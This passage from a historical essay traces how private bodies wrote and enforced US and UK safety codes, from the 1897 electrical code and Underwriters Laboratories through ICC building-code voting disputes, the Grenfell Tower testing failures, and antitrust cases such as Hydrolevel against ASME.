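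According to Earley, the committee tried to combine the best requirements from the American, English and German rules, and sent its draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe before settling the text. The final wire table suggests that the drafters did more than pick one of the existing figures. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, published in 1897, allowed 210 amperes in a No. 0000 wire with rubber insulation and 312 in one with weatherproof insulation. A note explains that the limit for rubber was lower because heat gradually spoils it, not because it might catch fire. Stone had asked at the conference whether heat would damage insulation, and Kennelly had replied that he knew of no danger at temperatures a hand could bear.

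The unanimous vote announced on the code's front page was by delegates from nine associations to recommend the code to their associations, which had not yet acted on it. All nine had approved it by 1899, according to the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus*. Three of the nine were insurers' bodies, and the title page called the code the "rules and requirements" of the National Board of Fire Underwriters.

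### Insurers, utilities and city inspectors

The code first became binding through contracts. In their 1899 book, the mill insurers advised owners to put two clauses in every contract for electrical work. One required the work to conform strictly to the code as printed in the book's latest edition. The other required fittings from the latest edition of the insurers' approved list, which they revised every quarter. This was dynamic reference by private agreement, so a contractor who signed had to keep up with the list.

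Insurers could also charge more for bad wiring. Members of the New York Fire Insurance Exchange, an association of insurers, pledged to follow common rates and could be fined for breaking its rules. The *Hand Book of the New York Fire Insurance Exchange* (Hess, 1903) lists an extra charge for defective electrical apparatus. An owner could keep bad wiring and pay the charge, but could not easily avoid the charge by switching to another member company. As with boilers, insurers could not put this pressure on owners who had no insurance.

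A lighting company could refuse to connect a building until an inspector had passed its wiring, which would affect uninsured owners too. It is unclear how often companies did this in the 1890s. They had a reason to hesitate, since every refusal delayed or lost a customer. They also had a reason to want stable rules. The lighting association's president told the conference that companies often had to discard large stocks of material that no longer met the rules.

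The code left many decisions to inspectors, most of whom worked for insurers at the time. The "Inspection Department having jurisdiction" could waive certain rules in writing and decide whether the case around a motor was an "approved" one. Anyone with a boiler's measurements could calculate its permitted pressure from the boiler code, but a motor's owner had no similar way to predict what an inspector would approve.

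City governments were already giving the underwriters' rules legal force before 1897. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity told the conference that his city's manual printed the rules together with the ordinances for enforcing them. "I would not put the rules on a basis of 'Please, will you,'" he said. Massachusetts required each of its cities to appoint an inspector of wires. Brophy, who represented both Boston's wire department and the lighting association, said established contractors gave little trouble. He wanted stronger laws against people who did cheap, unsafe work and hid it from the insurers and the city. Contract terms and insurance rates would do little to stop unreported work.

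Fire insurers paid for burned property, but city inspectors also had to consider people's lives. These interests conflicted over bus bars, the thick copper bars that distribute current behind a switchboard. Brophy said Boston could not allow bare bars on high-voltage circuits, because the public would hold his department responsible for any death. Merrill replied that 80 percent of plants had bare bars and would be hard to change. The 1897 code permitted bare bars, though other provisions protected station workers. For example, it recommended an insulated platform around high-voltage machines whose frames could not be insulated from the ground.

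### Underwriters Laboratories

Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, had another reason to care about the word "approved". Soon after working on fire hazards at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, where the jute front of an electrical display kept catching fire, he had founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to develop standards and tests for electrical equipment. In 1896 he was helping to draft the national code. At the conference he pointed out that the National Board of Fire Underwriters' existing rules printed "approved" in italics throughout, and he took the italics to mark additions to the lighting association's text. If he was right, the insurers had added the approval requirement.

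The requirement meant that somebody had to do the approving. Testing a type of switch once in a laboratory is more practical than asking every local inspector to judge it, and Merrill wanted rules that would "throw as few duties on the inspectors as possible". By 1915 the code's manual directed inventors to submit new devices to UL in Chicago or New York. The mill insurers had their own approved list.

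In 1911 the Underwriters' National Electric Association dissolved, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over as the code's sponsor. Merrill became NFPA's president that year. Earley adds that four presidents of UL have chaired the code committee, which he takes as evidence that installation rules matter to product safety. This overlap in roles is also a conflict of interest. A laboratory that charges for tests gets more work whenever the code requires a tested product. Its officers can write requirements that suit its test methods, and a manufacturer whose product fails may have to ask the same people to change the code.

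The best defence of this arrangement is that insurers pay for the fires if a laboratory close to them passes a dangerous switch, so they have a reason to want honest tests. A laboratory funded only by manufacturers' fees would lack that incentive. The National Board of Fire Underwriters had also raised the current permitted in the wire table before 1896, which let builders use less copper. This suggests that insurers did not simply demand the most expensive rule.

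But that incentive does not make insurers account for every harm or expense. A bare bus bar can kill someone by shock without costing a fire insurer anything. Building owners paid for the copper and the patented tubing, so an insurer could support an expensive rule that prevented very few fires. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company pointed out a limit to this when he warned that costly rules would discourage building and leave "no money to pay insurance premiums". Insurers also need some risk to insure, and they can tolerate a steady number of fires if premiums cover the losses. Their interest in fewer fires makes outright corruption of the tests less likely, but it does not justify letting the tester write the rules.

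### *State v. Crawford* and the question of delegation

Kansas put the code into state law in a fire-prevention act of 1911 with a single sentence: "All electric wiring shall be in accordance with the national electrical code." The act named no edition, although the code's sponsors revised the code every two years. The state then charged several theatre operators with misdemeanours because their wiring was not in conduit or armoured cable. A trial court threw out the charges, and the Supreme Court of Kansas agreed in *State v. Crawford* (1919).

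The court held the sentence "void for uncertainty", but most of its reasoning concerned delegation. Only the legislature could make law, and it could not pass that power to a private body, "however learned, wise and farsighted" the body might be. Judge Dawson, who wrote the opinion, also gave practical reasons. An owner might rewire a building to comply with the code, and the association might then meet in another city and change the rules. The average owner had no official way to learn the rules. Owners who disliked them would have to petition a conference of underwriters and electricians instead of their legislators.

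Later Kansas judges have treated the case as one about delegation. The state's supreme court cited it in *Gumbhir v. Kansas State Bd. of Pharmacy* (1980) for the rule against giving lawmaking power to a private body. The distinction between unlawful delegation and uncertainty matters to anyone drafting a statute, because clearer wording can fix only the uncertainty.

The court told the legislature to copy any rule it wanted into a bill and pass it in the usual way. That was hard to do with a technical manual that changed every two years, and it became harder as the code grew from 64 pages in 1897 to 901 in 2020. Legislatures found shorter methods. The simplest is a static reference, in which a law cites a fixed edition of a standard. The Kansas Legislature's *Adoption of standards* (2023) uses one to apply a 1975 private standard to the electrical systems of mobile homes.

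Another method is to have a public agency review and adopt each edition, as Kansas later did with its boiler rules. *Crawford* left some room for this. The court acknowledged that judges had allowed legislatures to punish breaches of rules made by official bodies such as railroad commissions, but objected that the people who wrote the electrical code had no official standing. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC Committee draft minutes* (2026) show a state committee reviewing the code's 2026 edition with a cost analysis. Minnesota therefore examines a new wiring code before applying it, although its boiler statute uses a dynamic reference.

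A 2018 Hawaii statute requires the state to adopt the newest edition of model codes, including the electrical code, within one year of publication, according to *Implementation of the National Electrical Code* (2020), a survey by the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA. The counties then have two years to adopt it locally. Public officials still have to act before a new edition becomes law, but they are not much of a check on the drafters because the statute requires them to adopt it.

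### One code, many editions

NFPA, which publishes the *National Electrical Code*, describes it as "Enforced in all 50 states", but this is only loosely true. NEMA's survey found no statewide adoption in Arizona, Illinois, Missouri, Nevada or, a century after *Crawford*, Kansas. Cities and counties in those states decided for themselves whether to adopt the code. Federal workplace regulators have also adopted it.

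States that do adopt it are often several editions apart. Eaton, an electrical equipment maker, used NFPA's data to show that in October 2025 the 2023 edition was in effect in 20 states, the 2020 edition in 19, the 2017 edition in five and the 2008 edition in two. *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code* (Morris, 2026) reports that Wisconsin moved from the 2017 edition to the 2023 edition in September 2026, when six states had already adopted the 2026 edition. Washington will switch to the 2026 edition on 31 December, according to *Washington Updates Electrical Safety Code and Workplace Accommodation Rules* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

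States also change the code when they adopt it. When Indiana adopted the 2008 edition, it deleted the requirements for tamper-resistant outlets, which keep children from pushing objects into the slots, and for arc-fault interrupters, which cut the power when they detect sparking. Iowa dropped some arc-fault requirements from the 2017 edition because its board considered the devices "new and unreliable".

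Manufacturers dislike this patchwork for the same reason that boiler makers disliked 22 stamps. They also have products to sell when a new edition requires them, so their complaints about slow states deserve some skepticism. A delay of a few years leaves people without a useful device, but it also lets a state see how the device performs in states that adopted it earlier. That only helps if somebody is checking, and adopting the code doesn't guarantee that anyone is. In 2020 Alaska had three inspectors for everywhere outside Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau.

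## Building codes: model codes, city law and the home builders, 1905–2026

In 1905 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association behind the electrical code, published a model code for whole buildings. According to *Fire Protection History-Part 44* (Schulte, 2011), the insurers meant it for large cities, and in 1914 they issued a version for small towns, "A Suggested Building Ordinance". Some cities instead based their codes on another city's. Case Western Reserve University's *Building Code of 1904* reports that 29 cities had done so with Cleveland's code within two years.

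Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, wanted a code that would make small houses cheaper to build. He appointed a Building Code Committee, which started work that June. According to Build's *A Code Based on Scientific Data* (2017), the committee sent out more than 1,000 copies of a draft in February 1922 and received 150 letters in reply. The final text, published that July, covered one- and two-family houses up to 30 feet high. It had 18 pages of rules and 71 pages of explanation, so a city could see the reason for a rule before adopting it.

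NIST's *Recommended Minimum Requirements for Small Dwelling Construction* says many people view Hoover's document as the first national model building code. The insurers' code is 17 years older, so that is true only if they mean the first from the federal government.

Associations of local building officials eventually took over the work. By the late twentieth century three of them published competing codes, each used mainly in its own region, so a company that built or sold across regions had to follow several sets of rules. The three associations set up the International Code Council (ICC) in 1994 to write a single set, which was first completed and published in 2000. International Code Council (2021), in a letter to Congress, said that all 50 states used at least some of its codes at state or local level. Its International Residential Code, which covers houses and townhouses of up to three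 storeys, was in use in 49. ICC sells the codes, which has led to lawsuits over who else may publish them.

### How a proposal becomes a city's law

ICC revises most of its codes every three years. Suppose an engineer thinks that new houses near rivers should have higher floors.

1. The engineer files a proposal online, which anyone can do, and ICC's staff assign it to a committee.
2. The committee takes testimony at two hearings and votes at each by simple majority. Public safety officials must hold at least a third of the seats. The other members include building owners, designers, insurers, builders and manufacturers.
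3. Anyone may then file a written comment. In the third year, government members debate the proposals that drew comments and vote on them at a public hearing. Proposals without comments go through as a block, and that vote is final, according to OBOA, the Ohio building officials' association.
4. Government members who stayed at home vote online, and ICC adds the two tallies together.
5. ICC's board, made up of 18 government officials, confirms the result and decides any appeals.
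6. A state or city adopts the new edition, usually with changes, or keeps the old one.

The committee's vote is not final, but it affects the majority needed later. Officials need a simple majority to uphold it and two-thirds to overturn it. According to the International Code Council's *Final Public Comment Hearing Results on the 2026 Proposed Changes* (2026), a proposal modified by a public comment also needs two-thirds and fails if it falls short.

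ICC reserved the final vote for officials because many of the people with the most expertise also had something to sell. *ICC Eliminates Governmental Voting in Model Energy Code* (Boyce 2021) quotes ICC's explanation that public safety officials "with no vested financial interest, can legitimately represent the public interest". These officials also have to enforce the code. The rule gives officials a stronger position than they had when the 1914 boiler code was drafted.

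More than 2,600 people cast over 240,000 votes on the 2021 codes, according to the International Code Council's *Procedural changes to the code development process* (2020), or about 92 votes each. Few officials can have studied 92 technical disputes closely, so many probably relied on the committees or on a voting guide. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) publishes a guide, and NAHB's *Code Development* encourages builders to share it with their local officials. Since 2026, voters have had to confirm that they have informed themselves, that they will not vote for their own financial benefit, and that they know the Council does not endorse any guide.

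### The home builders' four seats

In October 2019 the New York Times article *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* revealed a written agreement between the International Code Council (ICC) and the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB). According to the article's opening, reproduced by the Society of Environmental Journalists, the agreement guaranteed the builders four of the 11 voting seats on two important committees, one dealing with the construction of houses and the other with their energy use.

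The agreement dates from February 2002, when most places still used the regional codes and ICC needed allies to promote its own. In return for the seats, NAHB promised to support adoption of the Residential Code at every level of government. Ron Jones, a former NAHB board member, told the Times that the builders had taken ICC "hostage" by threatening to promote other codes. The threat was credible because the National Fire Protection Association was about to publish a rival building code. ICC describes the agreement as a way to involve the people who would use the code most. In 2011 its board extended the agreement to the residential part of the energy code.

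Under the voting rules, the four builders could defeat a proposal in committee if two other members joined them. Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes* explains that each committee had 12 members, with the chairman voting only to break a tie. A proposal therefore needed six of the 11 ordinary votes, and if all four builders opposed it, six of the other seven members had to support it. Supporters of a defeated proposal then needed two-thirds of the government voters to revive it.

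The builders did not necessarily vote together. NAHB's chairman, Greg Ugalde, said its nominees made up their own minds, and antitrust law limits some kinds of coordination on such committees. But the association was pleased with the results. In 2015 it told members that committees had agreed with it on 81 percent of the 259 proposals it took a position on, and that only 6 percent of the proposals it opposed had got through the committee hearings unchanged.

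The slowdown in the energy code is the main evidence of harm. The 2009 and 2012 editions together cut homeowners' energy costs by 32 percent from the 2006 level, according to the Department of Energy analysis that the Times cited. The 2015 edition saved less than 1 percent more, and the 2018 edition less than 2 percent. The slowdown began with the first edition written after the board extended the agreement. However, the earlier editions may also have used up the cheapest improvements, and committee members with no link to NAHB could have had their own doubts about cost.

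The online vote of late 2019 suggests that the seats mattered but did not amount to a veto. A record number of state and local officials voted, and they approved 20 proposals that had lost at two hearings. NAHB then challenged those proposals (NAHB, 2020). The resulting 2021 energy code was expected to make houses 8 to 14 percent more efficient than under the 2018 edition. The voters evidently thought that cheap improvements were still available. The two-thirds rule protected the committee's decisions mainly when few officials voted.

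ICC denied that builders had disproportionate control. It told Congress that officials cast the final vote, that its board approved every nominee, and that other groups had reserved seats too. Fire chiefs, for example, had two seats on the fire code committee. The pool industry's association nominated a third of the swimming pool committee, and the American Gas Association proposed half of the fuel gas committee. These examples show that ICC had not singled out the builders for favours, but also that it had given other industries a share equal to or larger than the builders' on the committees that wrote the rules for those industries.

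An ICC vice president said that everyone involved in writing the codes knew about the agreement. But Earthjustice, an environmental law group, got to read it only after filing open-records requests with board members who worked for state and local governments. Even then, its lawyer could only take notes and agree on a summary with both parties. ICC still would not release the full text in 2019, though it enclosed a copy with its 2021 letter to Congress. Its published committee lists showed who represented NAHB, but not that the seats were guaranteed.

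### Sprinklers and the second chance at adoption

The home builders lost one of their biggest fights at ICC, over requiring sprinklers in new houses, but then defeated the requirement in most states. In September 2008, about 73 percent of voting government members supported requiring sprinklers in all new houses. ICC put the rule in the 2009 Residential Code, effective January 2011 for one- and two-family houses, and has kept it in later editions.

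Fire officials argued that people in a modern house may have only a few minutes to escape, and that a sprinkler can control a fire before the fire service arrives. A 2013 study for the National Fire Protection Association's research foundation put the average cost of installing sprinklers at $1.35 per square foot of sprinklered space, or about $3,200 for a house of 2,400 square feet. Builders replied that smoke alarms save most of the same lives at far lower cost, and that sprinklers cost much more where the water supply is poor. They also argued that most fire deaths happen in older houses, which the rule would not cover, though the same is true of almost any rule for new buildings.

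Pennsylvania law adopted each new ICC edition more or less automatically, so the sprinkler rule took effect in January 2011 without a separate vote by legislators. Legislators repealed it that April. The repeal act also required a two-thirds vote of a state advisory council to adopt future changes to the code, which made every later improvement harder to adopt, including those unrelated to sprinklers. Texas had gone further in 2009 by barring its cities from newly requiring sprinklers in one- and two-family houses. ProPublica reported in 2016 that industry groups had helped block mandatory sprinklers in at least 25 states. Only California and Maryland had adopted the requirement statewide.

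At ICC, opponents of sprinklers had needed to persuade building and fire officials who had heard days of technical testimony. ICC's restriction on who could vote had no effect in state legislatures, where opponents needed a majority of legislators. Most legislators knew little about sprinklers but knew their local builders. A state ban also overrode any city that still wanted to require sprinklers.

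NAHB had promised to support adoption of the Residential Code, but it could keep that promise while asking states to delete parts of it. In a letter to ICC, Ugalde (2019) encouraged states to consider the codes as "the foundation for updating their respective building codes", wording that left room for deletions. For the 2027 edition, NAHB plans to give its members a kit of cost analyses and recommended amendments to take to state and local governments.

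### The energy code leaves the officials' ballot

After the 2019 vote, industry groups appealed. ICC's board removed two measures from the 2021 energy code, which covered charging points for electric cars and wiring for replacing gas appliances later, but kept the 20 proposals that had been defeated twice. ICC's appeals board also suggested writing the energy code under the procedure ICC used for its technical standards instead. ICC's board agreed in March 2021.

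Under the new procedure, a committee makes the final decision, and the thousands of government members outside it have no vote. International Code Council (2021) announced that government regulators would hold a third of the committee's seats, other interest groups would share the rest, and no organisation would have reserved seats. NAHB therefore lost its guaranteed seats, but government officials lost much more. Nevada's energy office, for example, told the public that it would "no longer have the ability to vote" on the code.

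Supporters of the change said that energy rules had become too technical for a mass online vote, and that a committee that met regularly could question evidence and work through disagreements. Ruppenthal's *DOE, House Energy committee question proposed building energy code changes* reports that Chuck Fowke, then NAHB's chairman, said online voting allowed "political manipulation", and that Anne Anderson, an engineer on the appeals board and an NAHB member, complained that efficiency campaigners' voting guides made voting too easy. She had a point, given how many votes each official cast. But NAHB also publishes a voting guide, and ICC kept online voting for its other codes, which have the same problem.

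Opponents noticed that ICC had dropped the officials' vote just after officials had used it to overrule the committees. Of 207 written comments, 75 percent opposed the change, according to ENR's *International Code Council Approves Controversial Process Change*. They came from dozens of cities and states, architects, the state energy officials' association and others. In an edition of *CP#28-05*, its policy on writing codes, ICC promised that the board would not give up the principle of a final government vote unless two-thirds of the government and honorary members who responded agreed. The board seems to have put the energy code outside that promise by turning it into a standard.

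The board could still undo the new committees' work by interpreting the scope of the code. In 2024, it decided on appeal that some measures the committees had approved did not belong in the main body of the code, NAHB's *Some Controversial Provisions of 2024 IECC are Changed on Appeal* (2024) reports. New Buildings Institute's *The 2030 IECC* says that the appeals came from gas and property groups and that ICC's own staff had recommended rejecting them. The institute campaigns for low-carbon buildings and was on the losing side.

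ICC has since decided to split the energy code in two from 2030. The base code will cover conventional energy saving, and a second code, which ICC named the "Stretch" code in June 2026, will allow measures on matters such as renewable energy, car charging and greenhouse gases. International Code Council's *2030 IECC/IRC Chap. 11/IECC Expanded (IECCX) Scope & Intent Public Comment Responses* (2026) lowers the minimum share of government members from 33 percent to 25 percent on the base committees and 20 percent on the other committees. ICC points out that most standards bodies guarantee governments no seats. That comparison is fair for standards on products such as bolts or pipe fittings, but ICC had long presented government control as the reason to trust its codes.

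The split also changes which measures a committee can approve. For houses, the base code's test will be whether a measure pays for itself in about 12 years, the time a typical owner stays in a home. The second code allows 30 years. Insulation that costs $3,000 and saves $200 a year pays for itself in 15 years, so it would fail the base code's test even though it might last as long as the house. ICC argues that the first owner should not have to pay for savings that go to someone else. The counterargument is that the next owner cannot cheaply add insulation inside a finished wall, so the best time to install it is during construction.

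In NASEO (2026), their association's letter to the board, state energy officials objected that the split creates two base codes instead of one consensus code. In 2021 a Department of Energy official had questioned the need to take the vote away from local governments, but the department now opposes the 2024 energy code itself. U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Analysis Finds Proposed International Building Codes Would Cost Americans* (2026) estimates that adopting that code nationwide would cost $9.2 billion a year. ICC plans to publish the 2027 edition, the last before the split, on 31 December 2026.

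Officials still cast the final vote on ICC's other codes, but no longer on every proposal. Under a "three strikes" rule, a proposal that loses at both committee hearings and at the public hearing does not reach the online ballot. At the April 2026 hearing, officials voted individually on 31 proposals about the construction of houses, and the rule kept 11 of them off the ballot. In *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026), NAHB welcomes the rule as an answer to the 2019 vote and reports that it got the outcome it wanted on 85 percent of proposals affecting home building. But it lost on an important one, and the 2027 codes extend flood-resistant design to areas with a 1-in-500 chance of flooding each year.

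### Grenfell Tower and the capture of testing

A strict rule gives little protection if a dangerous product can pass the test. On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because a recent refurbishment had added cladding made of thin aluminium sheets with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

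Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from 2005 showing that they burned far more dangerously when bent into box shapes called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that the company had hidden this from the market. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, had sold its product for tall buildings for years on the basis of one 2005 test. A passing result applied only to the complete wall tested, but Kingspan kept relying on it after changing the product and after later tests had gone badly.

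Celotex made most of the insulation. Its first large-scale fire test failed in early 2014. For the second, it added fire-resisting boards to the test wall at critical points, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards, so a designer reading it could not know that the result depended on them. Celotex then sold the insulation as suitable for buildings over 18 metres.

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran that test. It was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997, and then depended heavily on fees from customers, including manufacturers whose products it tested. The inquiry found BRE complicit in Celotex's deception, and said that in some cases it had put keeping customers before rigour. Unlike Underwriters Laboratories in its early years, BRE had no backing from fire insurers. But privatisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the inquiry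 traced poor practice in BRE's work on external walls back to 1991, when the government still owned it.

The companies dispute parts of this account. Arconic denies concealing information or selling an unsafe product. Kingspan has apologised for past failings but correctly says that the inquiry identified the polyethylene panels, which Kingspan did not make, as the principal reason the fire spread.

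The government wrote the guidance that designers followed, *Approved Document B*, so private drafting was not the problem here. The guidance accepted a rating called Class 0 for the outer surface of tall buildings. The Class 0 tests mostly measured how a surface behaved in a fire, so a metal-faced panel could do well on them even if its core would burn once the metal gave way. In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a large test that BRE ran for the government. Officials did not publish the result or remove Class 0 from the guidance. The inquiry linked later inaction partly to the government's campaign to cut regulation, which made officials reluctant to propose stricter rules even after a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people.

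In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a regulator that must approve the design of tall residential buildings before work starts. The government removed Class 0 from the guidance in March 2025, almost eight years after the fire.

Testing has changed less. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. In February 2025 the government accepted the single regulator but refused to give it those two jobs, arguing that a body would have a conflict of interest in policing products it had certified. It instead proposed stricter oversight of the existing testing and certification bodies. Under that proposal, manufacturers would still choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, which is an older conflict of interest.

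## How companies steered code committees, and what the courts decided, since 1961

A company can keep a rival's product off the market by influencing the private body whose approval customers and inspectors rely on. In the United States, the rival's main remedy is the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law prohibiting agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A business harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses. The leading cases on safety codes concerned a laboratory test, a stamp, a letter of interpretation and a vote.

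### Gas burners without gas

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested burners in its own laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice without getting the seal, then sued the association and ten of its members. The defendants listed on the cover of Radiant's *Petitioner's Brief on the Merits* (1960) include gas utilities, pipeline companies and two stove makers.

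Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co* (1961). It also alleged that the utilities had agreed not to supply gas to burners without the seal. Such an agreement would have made a biased test more harmful, because customers who bought a Radiant burner despite the test result would have had no gas to run it.

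The lower courts dismissed the suit because the public could still buy plenty of other burners. The Supreme Court reversed in January 1961, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas could violate the Sherman Act even if it ruined only one small firm. The justices had to assume that Radiant's allegations were true, because the only question was whether it could sue. They did not decide whether its burner was safe or whether anyone had rigged the tests.

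### Who could have the boiler stamp

By 1970, 42 states had adopted the ASME code's rules for power boilers. A buyer or a state official could tell from ASME's stamp that a boiler met the code and had passed inspection.

In July 1970 the federal government sued ASME and the National Board for denying this advantage to foreign factories. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1970), they had done so since at least 1949. ASME refused its stamp to any factory outside the United States and Canada, and the National Board refused its own stamp to the same factories and would not register their boilers. Registration made it easier to move a boiler between states.

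When it announced the suit, the U.S. Department of Justice (1970) pointed out that many states and industrial buyers required one of the stamps. A factory in Germany, for example, could follow the entire code and still be unable to sell to them. The rule depended on the factory's location, so it also excluded American companies that made boilers abroad.

The government pointed out that seven of the nine members of the boiler committee's executive committee worked for domestic manufacturers, their suppliers or insurers that did business with them. Americans bought more than $1 billion of boilers and pressure vessels in 1967, and only a small percentage came from abroad. But the case never went to trial, so no court tested these allegations or heard ASME's reasons. One of those reasons may have been practical, since inspectors have to visit the factory and most qualified inspectors presumably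 worked in North America.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment* (1972) required ASME and the National Board to treat foreign factories like domestic ones. Both organisations consented to it without admitting anything. ASME could still require an inspector with a National Board commission, but the National Board had to give commissions to qualified people of any nationality. If a candidate could not find a local authority to give the examination, the National Board had to arrange for one or hold the examination in Columbus, Ohio. Inspection teams had to apply the same standards and charge the same rates abroad as they did at home. Where feasible, they had to combine visits to neighbouring factories so that manufacturers could share the travel costs. ASME and the National Board also had to give written reasons for turning down a foreign applicant.

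The judgment did not change the code or the membership of the committee that wrote it, and it expressly avoided approving or disapproving ASME's standards for boilers made by domestic manufacturers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion of the United States to Terminate a Legacy Antitrust Judgment* (2020) argued that the judgment no longer protected competition because of its age and changed circumstances. Nobody objected during the public comment period, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order Terminating Final Judgment* (2021) ended the judgment that January, after 48 years.

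### Hydrolevel and the loaded letter

While the government's suit was pending, two senior members of an ASME subcommittee helped one manufacturer use the boiler code against another without changing the code's text.

Boilers can explode when their water runs low, so paragraph HG-605 of the code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, which shows the water level. McDonnell & Miller (M&M), a Chicago company, had dominated the market for these cut-offs for decades. Its device used a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch. Hydrolevel, a small company that entered the market in 1965, used a fixed electric probe that cut off the fuel when the water dropped below it.

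Boiling water surges, so it can briefly uncover a probe even when the boiler has plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds so that these surges would not keep shutting the boiler down, as Lumbard (1981) explained for the Second Circuit in *Hydrolevel Corporation v. the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc*. The delay was compatible with the code if the installer put the probe high enough. If the water falls at v inches a minute and the delay lasts T minutes, the probe has to be at least v × T inches above the lowest visible part of the glass. If the water falls at half an inch a minute, a 90-second delay requires a margin of three quarters of an inch.

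In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought M&M's device for years, decided to switch to Hydrolevel's. M&M could respond through the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted the rules for heating boilers, because John James, M&M's vice president for research, was the subcommittee's vice chairman. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice president of the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler.

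James, Hardin and other M&M executives met that spring and planned a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a time delay. They met over dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago, according to *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a Texas A&M University teaching case for engineering students. James and Hardin drafted the letter to get a negative answer, and M&M's vice president for sales, Eugene Mitchell, signed it on 12 April.

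The letter did not mention Hydrolevel. It asked whether a cut-off had to operate immediately when the water reached the lowest visible part of the glass, or could be delayed until the water had fallen out of sight. It left out the third option, which made Hydrolevel's device acceptable: placing the probe higher, so that the delay ended while the water was still visible.

ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, Hardin, who had helped write it. The rules allowed him to answer without consulting other members if he classed his reply as an "unofficial communication". The boiler committee's secretary, a full-time ASME employee, signed Hardin's draft on 29 April without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

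The reply correctly restated the rule that the fuel must stop when the water reaches the bottom of the glass, but then warned that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" against the water falling to a dangerous level. That does not follow, because whether a delay is safe depends on where the probe is. ASME's own lawyer later admitted that "the loaded letter got a loaded response", according to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982).

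M&M put a copy of ASME's letter in a booklet for its salesmen called *The Opposition—Who They Are, How to Beat Them*. In the same booklet, Mitchell wrote that any delay would "very definitely be against the ASME Code" and told the salesmen to point this out to customers. His claim went further than ASME's letter, but the salesmen could now show the letter to customers who asked for proof.

Hartford's role complicates the argument that insurers judge safety honestly. A boiler insurer loses money when an unsafe device is approved, but little or nothing when a safe one is rejected. Hartford also had a business connection with M&M. Blackmun (1982) noted in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* that International Telephone and Telegraph, a conglomerate with a controlling interest in Hartford, acquired M&M within the year.

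### A correction that came too late

In January 1972, nine months after ASME sent the letter, Hydrolevel learned of it from a former customer. ASME kept the names of people who asked for interpretations secret, so Hydrolevel did not know M&M was behind the letter. It assumed ASME itself had circulated the letter and demanded a correction.

By the time the subcommittee considered the complaint in May, Hardin had resigned and James was chairman. James gave up the chair for the discussion but afterwards reported the subcommittee's recommendation to the main committee. In June ASME wrote to Hydrolevel that the code was not intended to prohibit time delays. At James's suggestion, it added a paragraph warning that the delay had to end before the water fell below the visible part of the glass. The letter stated the rule accurately and should have cleared Hydrolevel's device. But ASME sent this correction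 to Hydrolevel, while M&M's salesmen and customers still had the original letter.

Many buyers continued to think that the device violated the code. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, an ASME ethics committee investigated and concluded that all the society's officials had acted properly. It had not discovered that James helped write the inquiry. James told a Senate subcommittee about this in March 1975 and said he had destroyed his correspondence with Hardin after hearing about the newspaper's investigation.

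Hydrolevel sued ASME, M&M and Hartford that August. M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, so only ASME went to trial. ASME argued that poor marketing and a defective product had ruined Hydrolevel. The jury disagreed and put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and tripled the remainder to $7.5 million. By then Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, apart from the lawsuit, for $86,000.

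### Why ASME had to pay

Hardin had acted for M&M's benefit, and ASME had gained nothing from his letter. The trial judge therefore told the jury that ASME was liable only if it had later approved its officials' actions or if they had been trying to advance its interests. The jury still found against ASME, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict on a broader theory, apparent authority. This theory makes an organisation liable for an official's statement if outsiders reasonably believe he is speaking for it, whatever his private motive.

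The Supreme Court agreed in May 1982. Six justices voted against ASME, but only five accepted apparent authority as the reason. Chief Justice Burger would have relied on the narrower ground that ASME had ratified the scheme.

Blackmun, who wrote the majority opinion, reasoned that customers paid attention to the letter because it came from ASME, whose boiler code was law in 46 states. He argued that the best way to prevent another such letter was to hold ASME liable whenever an official misused its name, which would give it a reason to supervise its officials. If ASME were liable only for conduct that it knew about and approved, it could avoid liability by not checking what they did. He added that ASME's non-profit status did not matter, because the society earned fees and prestige from its codes.

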